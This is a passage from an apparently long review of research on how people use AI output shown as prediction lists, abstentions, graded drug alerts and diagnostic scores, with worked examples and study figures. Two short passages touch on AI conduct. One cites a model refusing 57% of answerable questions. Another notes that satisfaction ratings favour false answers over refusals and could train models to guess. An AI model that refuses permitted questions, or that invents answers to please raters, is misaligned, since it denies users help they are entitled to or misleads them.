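so a high score means the app did badly. If the app gave the right labels probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%, the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90.

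Next they rank the scores from smallest to largest and set the cut-off at the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cars and 1 − α is the target rate. With nine cars and a target of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.70. A tenth car from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores, so there is an 80% chance that its score is no higher than the cut-off.

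Finally, for a new car, the app lists every label that scores 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

| Car | Excellent | Good | Fair | Poor | List shown to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 85% | 10% | 1% | Good |
| B | 5% | 37% | 48% | 10% | Good or fair |
| C | 3% | 31% | 34% | 32% | Good, fair or poor |
| D | 1% | 31% | 65% | 3% | Good or fair |

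The list grows as the app becomes less sure. A list of all four labels would leave the whole choice to the buyer, much as an abstention does. In this simple version, the list is empty if no label reaches 30%.

The method's main attraction is that the 80% rate holds even if the app's probabilities are badly calibrated. An overconfident app will have high scores on some of the nine cars, which raises the cut-off and lengthens its lists. But the guarantee assumes that new cars resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and it covers all cars taken together. If one car in ten is rusty, the lists could reach 80% overall while including the right rating for 84% of the other cars but only 44% of the rusty ones.

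### Do lists help people choose?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested such lists in a randomised trial with 450 people (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, the emotion in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name referred to in a Wikipedia sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal list. The researchers set the conformal lists to contain the right label about as often as the three-label lists, and told participants that rate. Everyone could choose any label, listed or not, and learned the right answer after each choice.

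| Task | Possible labels | Model's first choice right | Average length of conformal list | Right label on conformal list | Chose outside conformal list | Chose outside three-label list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83% | 1.7 | 94% | 5% | 3% |
| Emotions | 10 | 67% | 2.5 | 92% | 8% | 6% |
| Names | 10 | 91% | 1.8 | 98% | 1% | 1% |

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three-label lists in all three tasks. On emotions, they scored 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three labels. People with conformal lists also did better than people without help. But always accepting the model's first choice would have scored 67% on emotions, and would also have beaten people with lists on names. People with a list did better than the model alone only on objects.

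No group in the trial saw only the model's first choice, so we can't tell whether a list is better than a single answer. The gains were largest when the conformal list had only one label, and accuracy fell as the lists grew longer. When the researchers lengthened the emotion lists slightly, to an average of 2.8 labels, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Much of the conformal lists' advantage over three-label lists may therefore come from showing a single answer when the model is confident. People without help also made more mistakes on the cases with longer lists, so list length at least marked the hard cases.

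*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did compare lists with single answers, in a large online experiment. On easy images, people were no more accurate with conformal lists than with the model's first choice, and sometimes less accurate. The lists had some advantage on images unlike the model's training images, especially when the lists were short. This is compatible with Cresswell and colleagues' results. The first choice is usually right on an easy image, so the other answers are a distraction. When the first choice is less reliable, an alternative is more likely to be useful, provided there aren't too many. An earlier comparison by Babbar and colleagues is weaker evidence because, as Cresswell and colleagues point out, the experimenters hand-picked images to highlight cases where the first choice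 was wrong or the lists were short.

### Should people be free to leave the list?

Choosing a label that isn't on the AI's list is the closest equivalent to overriding a single answer. People should do this when, and only when, the list lacks the right label, so the useful measure is how much more often they leave lists that lack it than lists that include it.

In the emotions task, people chose outside the conformal list 8% of the time, and the list lacked the right label about 8% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that lists of varying length may better convey when to trust them. But the similar rates don't show whether people rejected the faulty lists, because the rates would also match if people rejected lists at random and so accepted 92% of the faulty ones.

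Most errors in that task were wrong choices from the list rather than answers from outside it. People chose from the list 92% of the time but were right only 59% of the time, so at least a third of all their answers were on the list but wrong. Even if every list that lacked the right emotion led to one of these errors, people still picked a wrong emotion when the right one was listed in about 25 of every 100 cases. The 92% acceptance rate doesn't show any of these errors because it counts every choice from the list, right or wrong.

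In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared people who had to choose from the system's list of possible answers with people who could choose any label. In their study of 2,751 participants, those restricted to the list performed better. This suggests that when people chose an answer outside the list, the list more often contained the right answer than lacked it.

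Requiring people to choose from a list prevents them from overriding it, so anyone who would have recognised the right label alone will fail if the list omits it. A later paper, *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), calls this counterfactual harm and gives a method for keeping it below a rate the designers choose. Using decisions from two studies of people, the paper shows that reducing the harm can lower average accuracy. Designers who want to protect people who would have been right alone may therefore have to accept more mistakes from others.

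### Why acceptance rates aren't comparable

A longer list is easier to agree with. With ten possible labels, someone who ignores the machine and guesses at random will match a single answer 10% of the time and a three-label list 30% of the time. A list of all ten labels would have an acceptance rate of 100% but be no help. To compare formats fairly, researchers would have to account for how often people would choose a listed label without seeing the list, as LeClerc did for recommendations to salt the roads.

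Ranges have the same problem, and weight of advice doesn't solve it. Suppose the buyer's app values the car at €11,000 to €13,500, and weight of advice is calculated from the midpoint, €12,250. A buyer who starts at €11,500 and stays there has a weight of 0, the score for ignoring advice completely, even though that estimate is within the range. A buyer who moves from €10,000 to €11,000 has a weight of 0.44 and ends up at the bottom of the range. As ranges widen, more first estimates fall inside them, so people may appear to rely less on the machine while disagreeing with it less often.

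It is also unclear what a person should do with a list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, whereas decision theory offers much more guidance on the ideal use of calibrated probabilities. In the example above, cars B and D have the same list, so a buyer who sees only the list can't know that "fair" is considerably more likely for D.

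Researchers can compare formats by the quality of the final decision, counting the cost of mistakes and of checking. By that standard, a vague answer is sometimes enough. A buyer who would pay the asking price for a car in either good or fair condition doesn't need to know which it is. If the estimated range for the car's value lies entirely below the asking price, the buyer knows not to pay it, however wide the range is. If the asking price falls in the middle of the range, the buyer still doesn't know whether to pay it, and it may be worth paying a mechanic €100 to inspect the car.

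## What do people do when the machine declines to answer?

A system that abstains passes the case to a person without giving an answer. This prevents the person from accepting a wrong answer from the system, but they still have to decide, and the abstention itself may influence their decision.

Most systems that can decline to answer use selective prediction, in which the machine answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers to a person. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a paper on medical language models, describes this as trading coverage (the share of cases the machine answers) for lower risk (its error rate on those cases).

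Suppose the car-price app assesses 1,000 listings. It is 95% confident about 500 of them, 80% confident about 300 and 60% confident about 200, and its confidence is calibrated. Buyers who get no verdict judge the price themselves and are right 70% of the time.

| The app answers when its confidence is at least | Coverage | Error rate on answered listings | All decisions correct, if buyers follow every verdict |
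|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | 100% | 16.5% | 83.5% |
| 70% | 80% | 10.6% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.0% | 82.5% |

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate on answered listings, but the share of correct decisions overall peaks at the middle threshold. At the highest threshold, the app withholds 300 verdicts that are right 80% of the time, and buyers replace them with their own judgements, which are right 70% of the time. Deferring improves accuracy only if people do better than the machine on the cases it passes to them. If buyers were right on only 55% of the 200 hardest listings, the app should answer all 1,000.

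Language models can decline to answer a large share of the questions that have an answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an older model, Llama 3.1, had the lowest rate of invented facts when it answered, but refused 57% of the answerable questions.

### Animals in the Serengeti

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used an AI to detect animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The AI deferred on about 1,300 of 150,000 test images because its score fell in a middle range. It was right on 97.8% of the images it answered, and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

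The researchers estimate that this would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to at most three. But a person who sees only the deferred images would miss most of the AI's mistakes, because these figures imply that about six in seven were on images it answered.

In the experiment, 198 people recruited online each judged 80 deferred images, chosen so that the AI's prediction was right on half. Each person saw 20 images with each of four messages. A message could say that the AI had deferred, give its prediction, do both or do neither. Bondi and colleagues give exact accuracy for two of the four messages. The other two accuracy figures here are calculated from the averages they report.

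| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | About 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | About 59% |

People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Telling them it had deferred raised their accuracy by three points on average, and showing them the prediction lowered it by about two and a half.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice as a sign that an image was hard and concentrated more. This is a guess, because the study did not record how long people spent on each image. People may instead have taken less care over images without the notice. The AI had deferred on every image, but each person saw the notice on only half of them and did not know about the other deferrals, so the images without it may have looked easy.

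### Avoiding bad influence, losing good advice

The main argument for abstention is that a withheld answer can't pull people's judgement towards it. The wildlife experiment shows that this effect, called anchoring, is a real problem. On images the AI got wrong, people were right 50.6% of the time without any message and 41.9% when they saw only its prediction.

The prediction helped by only 5.1 points on the images the AI got right. These results imply that people overrode 42% of wrong predictions and 29% of right ones, a d' of about 0.4. People who saw no message disagreed with the AI's hidden prediction on 51% of the images it got wrong and 34% of those it got right, also a d' of about 0.4. Seeing the prediction made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at spotting its errors.

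Whether to withhold an answer therefore depends on how likely it is to be right. Showing it pays if the share of such answers that are right is above

harm / (gain + harm)

where the gain is the rise in accuracy from seeing a right answer and the harm is the fall from seeing a wrong one. In the wildlife experiment that is 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7), or 63%. The real figure for deferred images was 57.7%, so withholding the predictions was the better choice, but only just. At that rate, showing them would have cost people less than one point of accuracy.

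Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found a higher break-even point in a simpler task. Their 108 British participants read phrases from shopping requests and decided whether each described a laptop or a jacket. On ten ambiguous phrases, a simulated system gave one group the right label, another the wrong label and a third no label. People were right 76% of the time with the right label, 42% with the wrong one and 69% with none. A right label raised accuracy by seven percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 27, so showing labels would improve accuracy overall only if more than 79% of them were right. The seven-point gain was not statistically significant, so the true break-even point could be higher.

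About half of the people who saw a label for every phrase said the labels hadn't influenced them, including 56% of those who received wrong ones. Telling people to ignore doubtful suggestions may therefore work less well than withholding them.

An available answer can also stop people from admitting they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answering difficult questions about films were much less likely to suspend judgement when they could ask an AI, even when all of its answers were wrong. This matters for overseers who can refer a case to someone else.

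Despite these benefits, deferral gives people the cases they are least likely to get right. Individual volunteers had matched the agreed label on about 96% of a broader set of Serengeti images, whereas participants in the experiment were right on 58% of deferred images when they saw no message. The two groups differed in experience, but participants also tended to fail on the same images as the AI. Without knowing its predictions, they were right on 66% of the images it got right and only about half of those it got wrong. Even with the most helpful message, participants were right on 61.9% of deferred images, only about four percentage points above the AI's own accuracy on them.

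### When a doctor knows the machine has deferred

A withheld answer might still influence people, because they know the machine withheld it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of these, or none.

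Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. Half saw the AI's score for the likelihood of each of the three causes. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so this was a much better deferral system than anyone could build in practice. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's score was mostly wrong.

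| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. A shift towards caution about treating can't fully explain this, because it would also have reduced unneeded treatments below the level without AI. The ability to tell patients who needed a treatment from those who didn't, measured as d', was about 0.7 without AI, 0.4 with deferral and 0.1 with misleading scores.

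Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral to mean that the AI had found nothing, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the scores still shown for the other causes may have drawn attention away from the missing one. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, though the experienced group also differed in age and profession.

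Missed treatments increased by almost the same amount in both groups, and tiredness may explain some of the increase because the cases without AI always came first. The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. Still, the results cast doubt on the common shortcut of estimating how well deferral works by combining a machine's answers with decisions people made before the machine existed.

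### Breast screening, simulated and real

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI that classified mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, as normal or suspicious when it was confident and referred the rest to a radiologist. No radiologist worked with the AI. As a shortcut, the researchers combined its decisions on the confident cases with the decisions radiologists had recorded years earlier on the others.

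When the AI decided every case, it did worse than a single radiologist on scans from two screening sites it hadn't learned from. It found 84.6% of the cancers to the radiologist's 87.2%, and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women to the radiologist's 93.4%. Combining the two in a simulation beat the radiologist alone by 2.6 percentage points on cancers and one point on healthy women, while the AI cleared 63% of the scans by itself. This result comes only from a simulation, and other work on deferral has the same limitation. Google DeepMind (2023) describes its system CoDoC, which determines when to rely on an AI and when to defer to a clinician, as a proposal for "a hypothetical medical setting".

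*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed a version of the breast-screening system as 119 German radiologists used it in live screening. The AI tagged more than half of the scans as normal, gave no assessment of most of the others, and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every scan. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

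This study has the best available evidence on another possible drawback of abstention. If a machine abstains when its confidence is low, people may assume its other answers are safe and check them less. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. That may be a sensible use of time, because scans tagged as normal are probably easier to read. The researchers couldn't time radiologists who worked without the AI, so we don't know how much the tag itself sped up reading.

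The cancer counts are a little more worrying. The AI also classified the scans in the comparison group, where radiologists made their decisions without its software. Among scans it considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in about 155,000 with AI support (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in about 107,000 without it (2.3 per 10,000). Reduced scrutiny would produce this pattern. But the counts are small, and radiologists chose which software to use for each scan, sometimes after seeing the tag. They also recalled a slightly higher share of the women with "normal" scans when they had AI support (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking. The evidence that the tag led to missed cancers is weak, and the AI group found more cancers overall. Vara, which makes the system, funded the simulation and employed some of the researchers in both studies.

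A trial of 31,301 women in Spain went further and let the AI clear low-risk scans without a human check. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared this system, in which two radiologists read the remaining scans with AI support, with ordinary reading by two radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read about a third of the scans under the new system, and both cancer detection and recalls rose by about 15%. Because the AI also assisted with the referred scans, the trial doesn't isolate the effect of deferral.

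### When a chatbot says it doesn't know

Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. The study showed 599 Americans 18 questions with prepared replies. Depending on the group, the AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, and half of its actual answers were false. If developers train models on such satisfaction ratings, they may teach the models to guess.

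A refusal without a reason scored 1.23 out of five for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91 when the AI refused twice. When it refused four times, adding one made no significant difference.

Refusals did not detectably change people's overall rating of the system, which included whether they intended to use it again. But people who strongly dislike uncertainty preferred the system that always answered. Papenmeier and colleagues also found no difference in trust between a system that abstained and one that always gave a label.

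Nahar and colleagues found that people judged an AI's answers, both true and false, to be about as accurate when it sometimes refused to answer as when it never did. This is some reassurance that refusals don't make people scrutinize the remaining answers less, although participants only rated the answers and never had to act on them.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured how people used advice after an AI had declined to answer earlier questions. For each of eight personal finance decisions, the 455 participants gave an answer, saw the AI's reply, and then kept or changed their answer. For one group, the AI replied "No advice available" to two of the middle four questions, chosen at random. The other group always received advice. On the last two questions, everyone received a recommendation that differed from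 their initial answer.

| | Switched after constant advice | Switched after abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as most expert (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention clearly differed between the two groups, although the fall among the less confident majority could be due to chance. Averaged across all participants, the two effects roughly cancel out, making it look as if abstention made no difference.

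The self-rated experts seem to have tired of constant advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time at first and 41% later, while acceptance held up among those who experienced abstentions. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing each recommendation, which these experts rated lower when the AI sometimes abstained. But the researchers estimate that this effort explains only about two points of the 15-point difference in switching.

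The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether abstentions would also make self-rated experts more likely to accept a wrong answer. The AI also abstained at random, whereas a real system's abstentions would give people information about which questions were hard.

There is less evidence on whether a refusal leads people to check elsewhere. Kim and colleagues found that people searched the web more often after a hedged answer than after an unhedged one, but neither of these 2026 experiments recorded searches after a refusal. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of AVA, an AI tool for research on policy and development that explains why it can't answer. One user found even an "I don't know" very useful. Another said they would just use Google if the tool kept giving that reply. Someone who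 looks for the answer elsewhere is at least less likely to act on a guess, though a developer might count them as a lost user.

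## How do clinicians respond to graded alerts and diagnostic scores?

Hospital prescribing software provides a large record of overrides in routine care. When a doctor orders a drug that could interact dangerously with another, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated an average override rate of about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

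Many hospitals grade the alerts by severity. The grade indicates how much harm a drug interaction could do, so it corresponds to the loss L in the car buyer's rule for when to check, not to the probability p. The alerts are still a useful comparison because the grades are about as coarse as a label such as "high confidence".

### Severity tiers and hard stops

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over a year from February 2004. Both used the same service to detect drug interactions, and the service produced 71,350 alerts in total. Only one hospital displayed the alerts in tiers by severity.

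| Alerts | Accepted at the hospital with tiers | Accepted at the hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

At the hospital with tiers, the most severe alerts were hard stops, which prevented doctors from going ahead with the order, so the 100% figure doesn't measure persuasion. At the other hospital, doctors could dismiss the same alerts. The tiers therefore changed what doctors could do as well as what they read, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of the label alone.

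The moderate alerts make a fairer comparison, because doctors at both hospitals could override them. *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), a slide from a conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the hospital without tiers showed every alert in the same interruptive form that the other hospital used for its middle tier. A companion slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted more moderate alerts because fewer alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but they may also have accepted more because they could infer from an interruption that the alert was fairly serious. The hospitals also had different doctors and patients, and nobody assigned the displays at random.

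Doctors whose alerts were not graded by severity still accepted severe alerts more than three times as often as moderate ones. They evidently recognised many of the dangerous drug combinations on their own, so grades would have given them less new information.

In a later study, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues followed 3,277 outpatient clinicians as their organisation replaced its in-house record system with a commercial one. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe tier of alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for the medium tier, while the number of interruptive alerts rose sixfold.

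Clinicians probably couldn't dismiss the most severe alerts in the old system, given the earlier figure of 100%. Once they could, they accepted those alerts barely more often than the medium ones. The difference should have been larger if they were responding to severity. But the many additional alerts may have led clinicians to dismiss all of them without reading, so the study can't separate the effect of removing the hard stop from that of the extra interruptions.

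*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger example, from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as irrational, for reasons such as a wrong dose or a duplicate drug, and assigned each one of three levels.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
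|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

Again, the level determined how hard the alert was to dismiss. The hospital issued 97% of the flagged prescriptions for which doctors had documented a reason for dismissing the alert. The levels may also have covered different kinds of problem. Across all levels, doctors or pharmacists stopped 68% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis.

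To isolate the label's effect, a hospital would have to randomly show the same alert as "severe" to some doctors and "moderate" to others, and make both versions equally easy to dismiss. None of these studies did that. They instead support the conclusion that people override alerts less when overriding takes more effort.

The effort needed to override an alert can delay treatment when the machine is wrong. Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard-stop alert in a randomised trial. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the alert was extremely effective at changing prescriptions, but it delayed treatment for four patients who needed the drug immediately. A high acceptance rate for such an alert includes cases where a doctor had a good reason to override it but no quick way to do so.

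### One AI, several forms of output

Diagnostic AI allows a cleaner test, because researchers can show clinicians the same program's output in different forms and compare their answers with a confirmed diagnosis. In the best-known example, *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 participants chose among seven diagnoses for images of skin lesions, first alone and then with AI help. They came from 41 countries, and most were dermatologists or training to be.

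The help included the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and similar images with known diagnoses. Seeing the seven probabilities raised participants' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but the other two forms of help did not improve it.

The successful format matched the choice participants had to make. Several of the seven diagnoses are malignant, so a doctor can't tell which one to choose from a high probability of malignancy alone. If the study had scored only the decision to remove the lesion, the single probability might have done better. The result is therefore better evidence for matching the output to the decision than for giving people more numbers.

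The same format also made errors more persuasive. The least experienced participants gained most from good advice, but participants at every level of experience, including experts, did worse when the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis.

That study is more than six years old, and its AI was an image classifier without explanations. In a newer trial, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*) asked 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely to diagnose strep throat from a photograph and a list of symptoms. For the first four cases, all of them saw a Centor score, a standard estimate of the likelihood of strep based on a patient's age and symptoms. For the next four, they saw a simulated AI's positive or negative verdict with one of three additions: figures for the AI's accuracy,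 a chart of the features behind the verdict, or similar photographs.

Clinicians diagnosed patients more accurately with the AI than with the Centor score, and they agreed with the AI more often. But they said they trusted the AI less, and they referred more patients for in-person testing when they used it. An agreement rate therefore doesn't measure whether people who agree with a machine's answer still want to check it.

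The AI's advantage may have come largely from the form of its advice. The Centor score gave a likelihood of only 11–17% for patients who had strep, compared with 5–10% for those who didn't. A clinician who read 11–17% literally would diagnose all the patients with strep as negative, although they made up half of the cases in the study. Gomez and colleagues counted a diagnosis of strep as agreement with the higher likelihoods, so a clinician who read the score literally could be counted as disagreeing with it. The AI gave a yes-or-no verdict that was right every time, so the study couldn't test whether any of the additions helped clinicians reject a wrong verdict. It also had no group that saw the verdict without an addition.

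### How radiologists weigh a probability against their own reading

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for possible findings and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. The radiologists gave their own probabilities, so the researchers could estimate how much weight the radiologists put on the AI's.

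The patient's history improved the radiologists' assessments, but on average the AI's probabilities did not. Probabilities close to zero or 100% improved the assessments, while intermediate probabilities made them worse. The researchers attribute the missed benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image.

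An invented case shows how these mistakes work. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. After looking at an X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 60%. If the two had independent evidence, the correct way to combine them would be

odds = radiologist's odds × AI's odds / odds for the average patient

The combined odds are 0.25 × 1.5 / 0.111, or about 3.4, which is a probability of 77%. This is higher than either estimate because both are above the 10% probability for patients in general, so each is evidence for the condition.

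Now suppose the AI has already accounted for everything the radiologist noticed. The radiologist's reading then adds nothing, and the right answer is the AI's 60%. A radiologist who makes both mistakes counts their own reading in full but only, say, half of the AI's evidence, measured in log odds, and arrives at about 48%. If they report the condition whenever its probability is above 50%, they will wrongly override the AI.

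Even when the AI's 60% is calibrated, a radiologist can't tell from it how much of the underlying evidence they have already counted. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the AI or a radiologist decide a case alone than to have a radiologist decide with the AI's help. The evidence on deferral suggests some caution about dividing cases this way, since clinicians in the respiratory-failure experiment missed more treatments when they knew the AI had passed a case to them.

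### Overrides that no clinician made

Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report a far stronger effect of stated confidence. After they introduced a new way of scoring an AI's diagnoses, the override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29%. The rate was 1.7% for diagnoses with 90–99% confidence and 99.3% for those with 70–79%. They describe these figures as evidence of clinicians' acceptance and trust.

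No clinician accepted or overrode any of the diagnoses. Yu and colleagues took 6,689 records of heart and circulatory disease from a Boston hospital, covering admissions between 2001 and 2012, and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, produce a diagnosis for each. The model also stated its confidence and rated how clearly it could explain itself. A formula then decided whether the diagnosis counted as overridden:

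score = a × confidence + b × similarity + c × length

Confidence is the model's own figure, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1. Similarity measures how closely the diagnosis matches the one doctors recorded at the time. Length is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. The diagnosis counts as overridden if the score is below a threshold. The weights a, b and c and the threshold depend on how the model rated its own clarity.

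For a model that rates its clarity as moderate, the formula weights confidence at 0.6, similarity at 0.3 and length at 0.1, and the threshold is 0.65. A diagnosis of suitable length with a rescaled confidence of 0.95 scores 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67 before counting similarity, so it only needs to meet the separate similarity minimum of 0.1. At a confidence of 0.75, the same diagnosis starts with 0.55 and needs a similarity of at least 0.33 to reach the threshold.

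The formula rejects confident diagnoses less often because its designers gave confidence the most weight. It also sets a higher threshold for the lowest clarity rating, so more diagnoses fall below it, which is why clarity appears to reduce overrides from 73.9% to 49.3% between the lowest and middle ratings. The overall rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29% after the researchers adjusted the parameters and refined the model, but lowering the threshold is enough to reduce such a rate.

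The formula also couldn't be used this way on a ward, because calculating similarity requires the doctors' final diagnosis, which the AI would be there to help them reach. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted diagnoses were wrong. One of their counts is also wrong. They report 390 overrides out of 2,298 at high confidence, which would be 17%, but the other counts add up to the stated total only if the number was 40, which matches the 1.7%.

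Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's decisions with those of physicians, which might differ considerably. They cite a breast-cancer experiment by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan that did measure clinicians' responses. According to Yu and colleagues, high confidence scores increased trust but also led to over-reliance that reduced diagnostic accuracy, while low scores made clinicians slower and more cautious. If so, an override rate of 1.7% for confident diagnoses would be a reason to check how many of those diagnoses were wrong.

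### Asking physicians about a hypothetical case

In a randomised study, *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 American family doctors and internists about an imaginary tool called MedAssist. The patient was a 33-year-old woman with signs of either depression, for which the doctor might prescribe a drug, or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, for which the doctor might refer her to a specialist. The tool either placed her in the 95th percentile for treatment and recommended it, or placed her in the 52nd percentile and did not recommend it.

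The published study gives no result for this last difference, which Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) called the certainty of the AI's output in their study plan, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*. The published analysis covers the type of decision, the amount of information about the tool and the physicians' previous experience with AI.

A difference in physicians' decisions would have been hard to interpret in any case. The 95th percentile always came with advice to treat and the 52nd with advice not to, so the advice alone could have caused the difference. A percentile also ranks the patient against other people rather than measuring the tool's confidence, which could be high even for a patient near the middle.

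The study mostly reports physicians' attitudes. Half of the physicians read five sentences about MedAssist. The other half read ten, which also described where and on what data its developers had trained it and gave a measure of its accuracy. The extra information made no significant difference to the physicians' confidence or to how much they thought the tool had improved care. This is consistent with LeClerc's finding that explaining how advice works did little to make people use it.

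Physicians with previous experience of AI were more likely to say that the tool had improved their confidence and the patient's care, but they didn't trust the tool more than other physicians did. Those deciding on a prescription reported relying slightly more on their own examination than those deciding on a referral. The researchers couldn't assign experience, so other differences between the physicians may explain its apparent effect. Only about 4% of the 10,000 physicians in the sample took part, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

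### When is an override a mistake?

The drug-alert logs record real decisions, but the software may count an override when the doctor would say they followed the advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 92.2% of them. They justified 33% of these overrides by saying they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27.1% by saying they would adjust the dose as recommended.

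If all of those physicians did as they said, they departed from the advice on only about 37% of alerts. That figure is probably too low, because some may have chosen whichever reason let them continue. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that it is hard to tell from common reasons such as "will monitor" whether doctors had simply tired of alerts. The logs would need to record whether the monitoring took place.

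Many alerts also need no action. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, researchers judged that only one alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The other alerts covered problems that doctors were already dealing with or that didn't matter for that patient. If the same proportion applied to alerts that interrupt doctors as they prescribe, a doctor with perfect judgement would override 91% of them.

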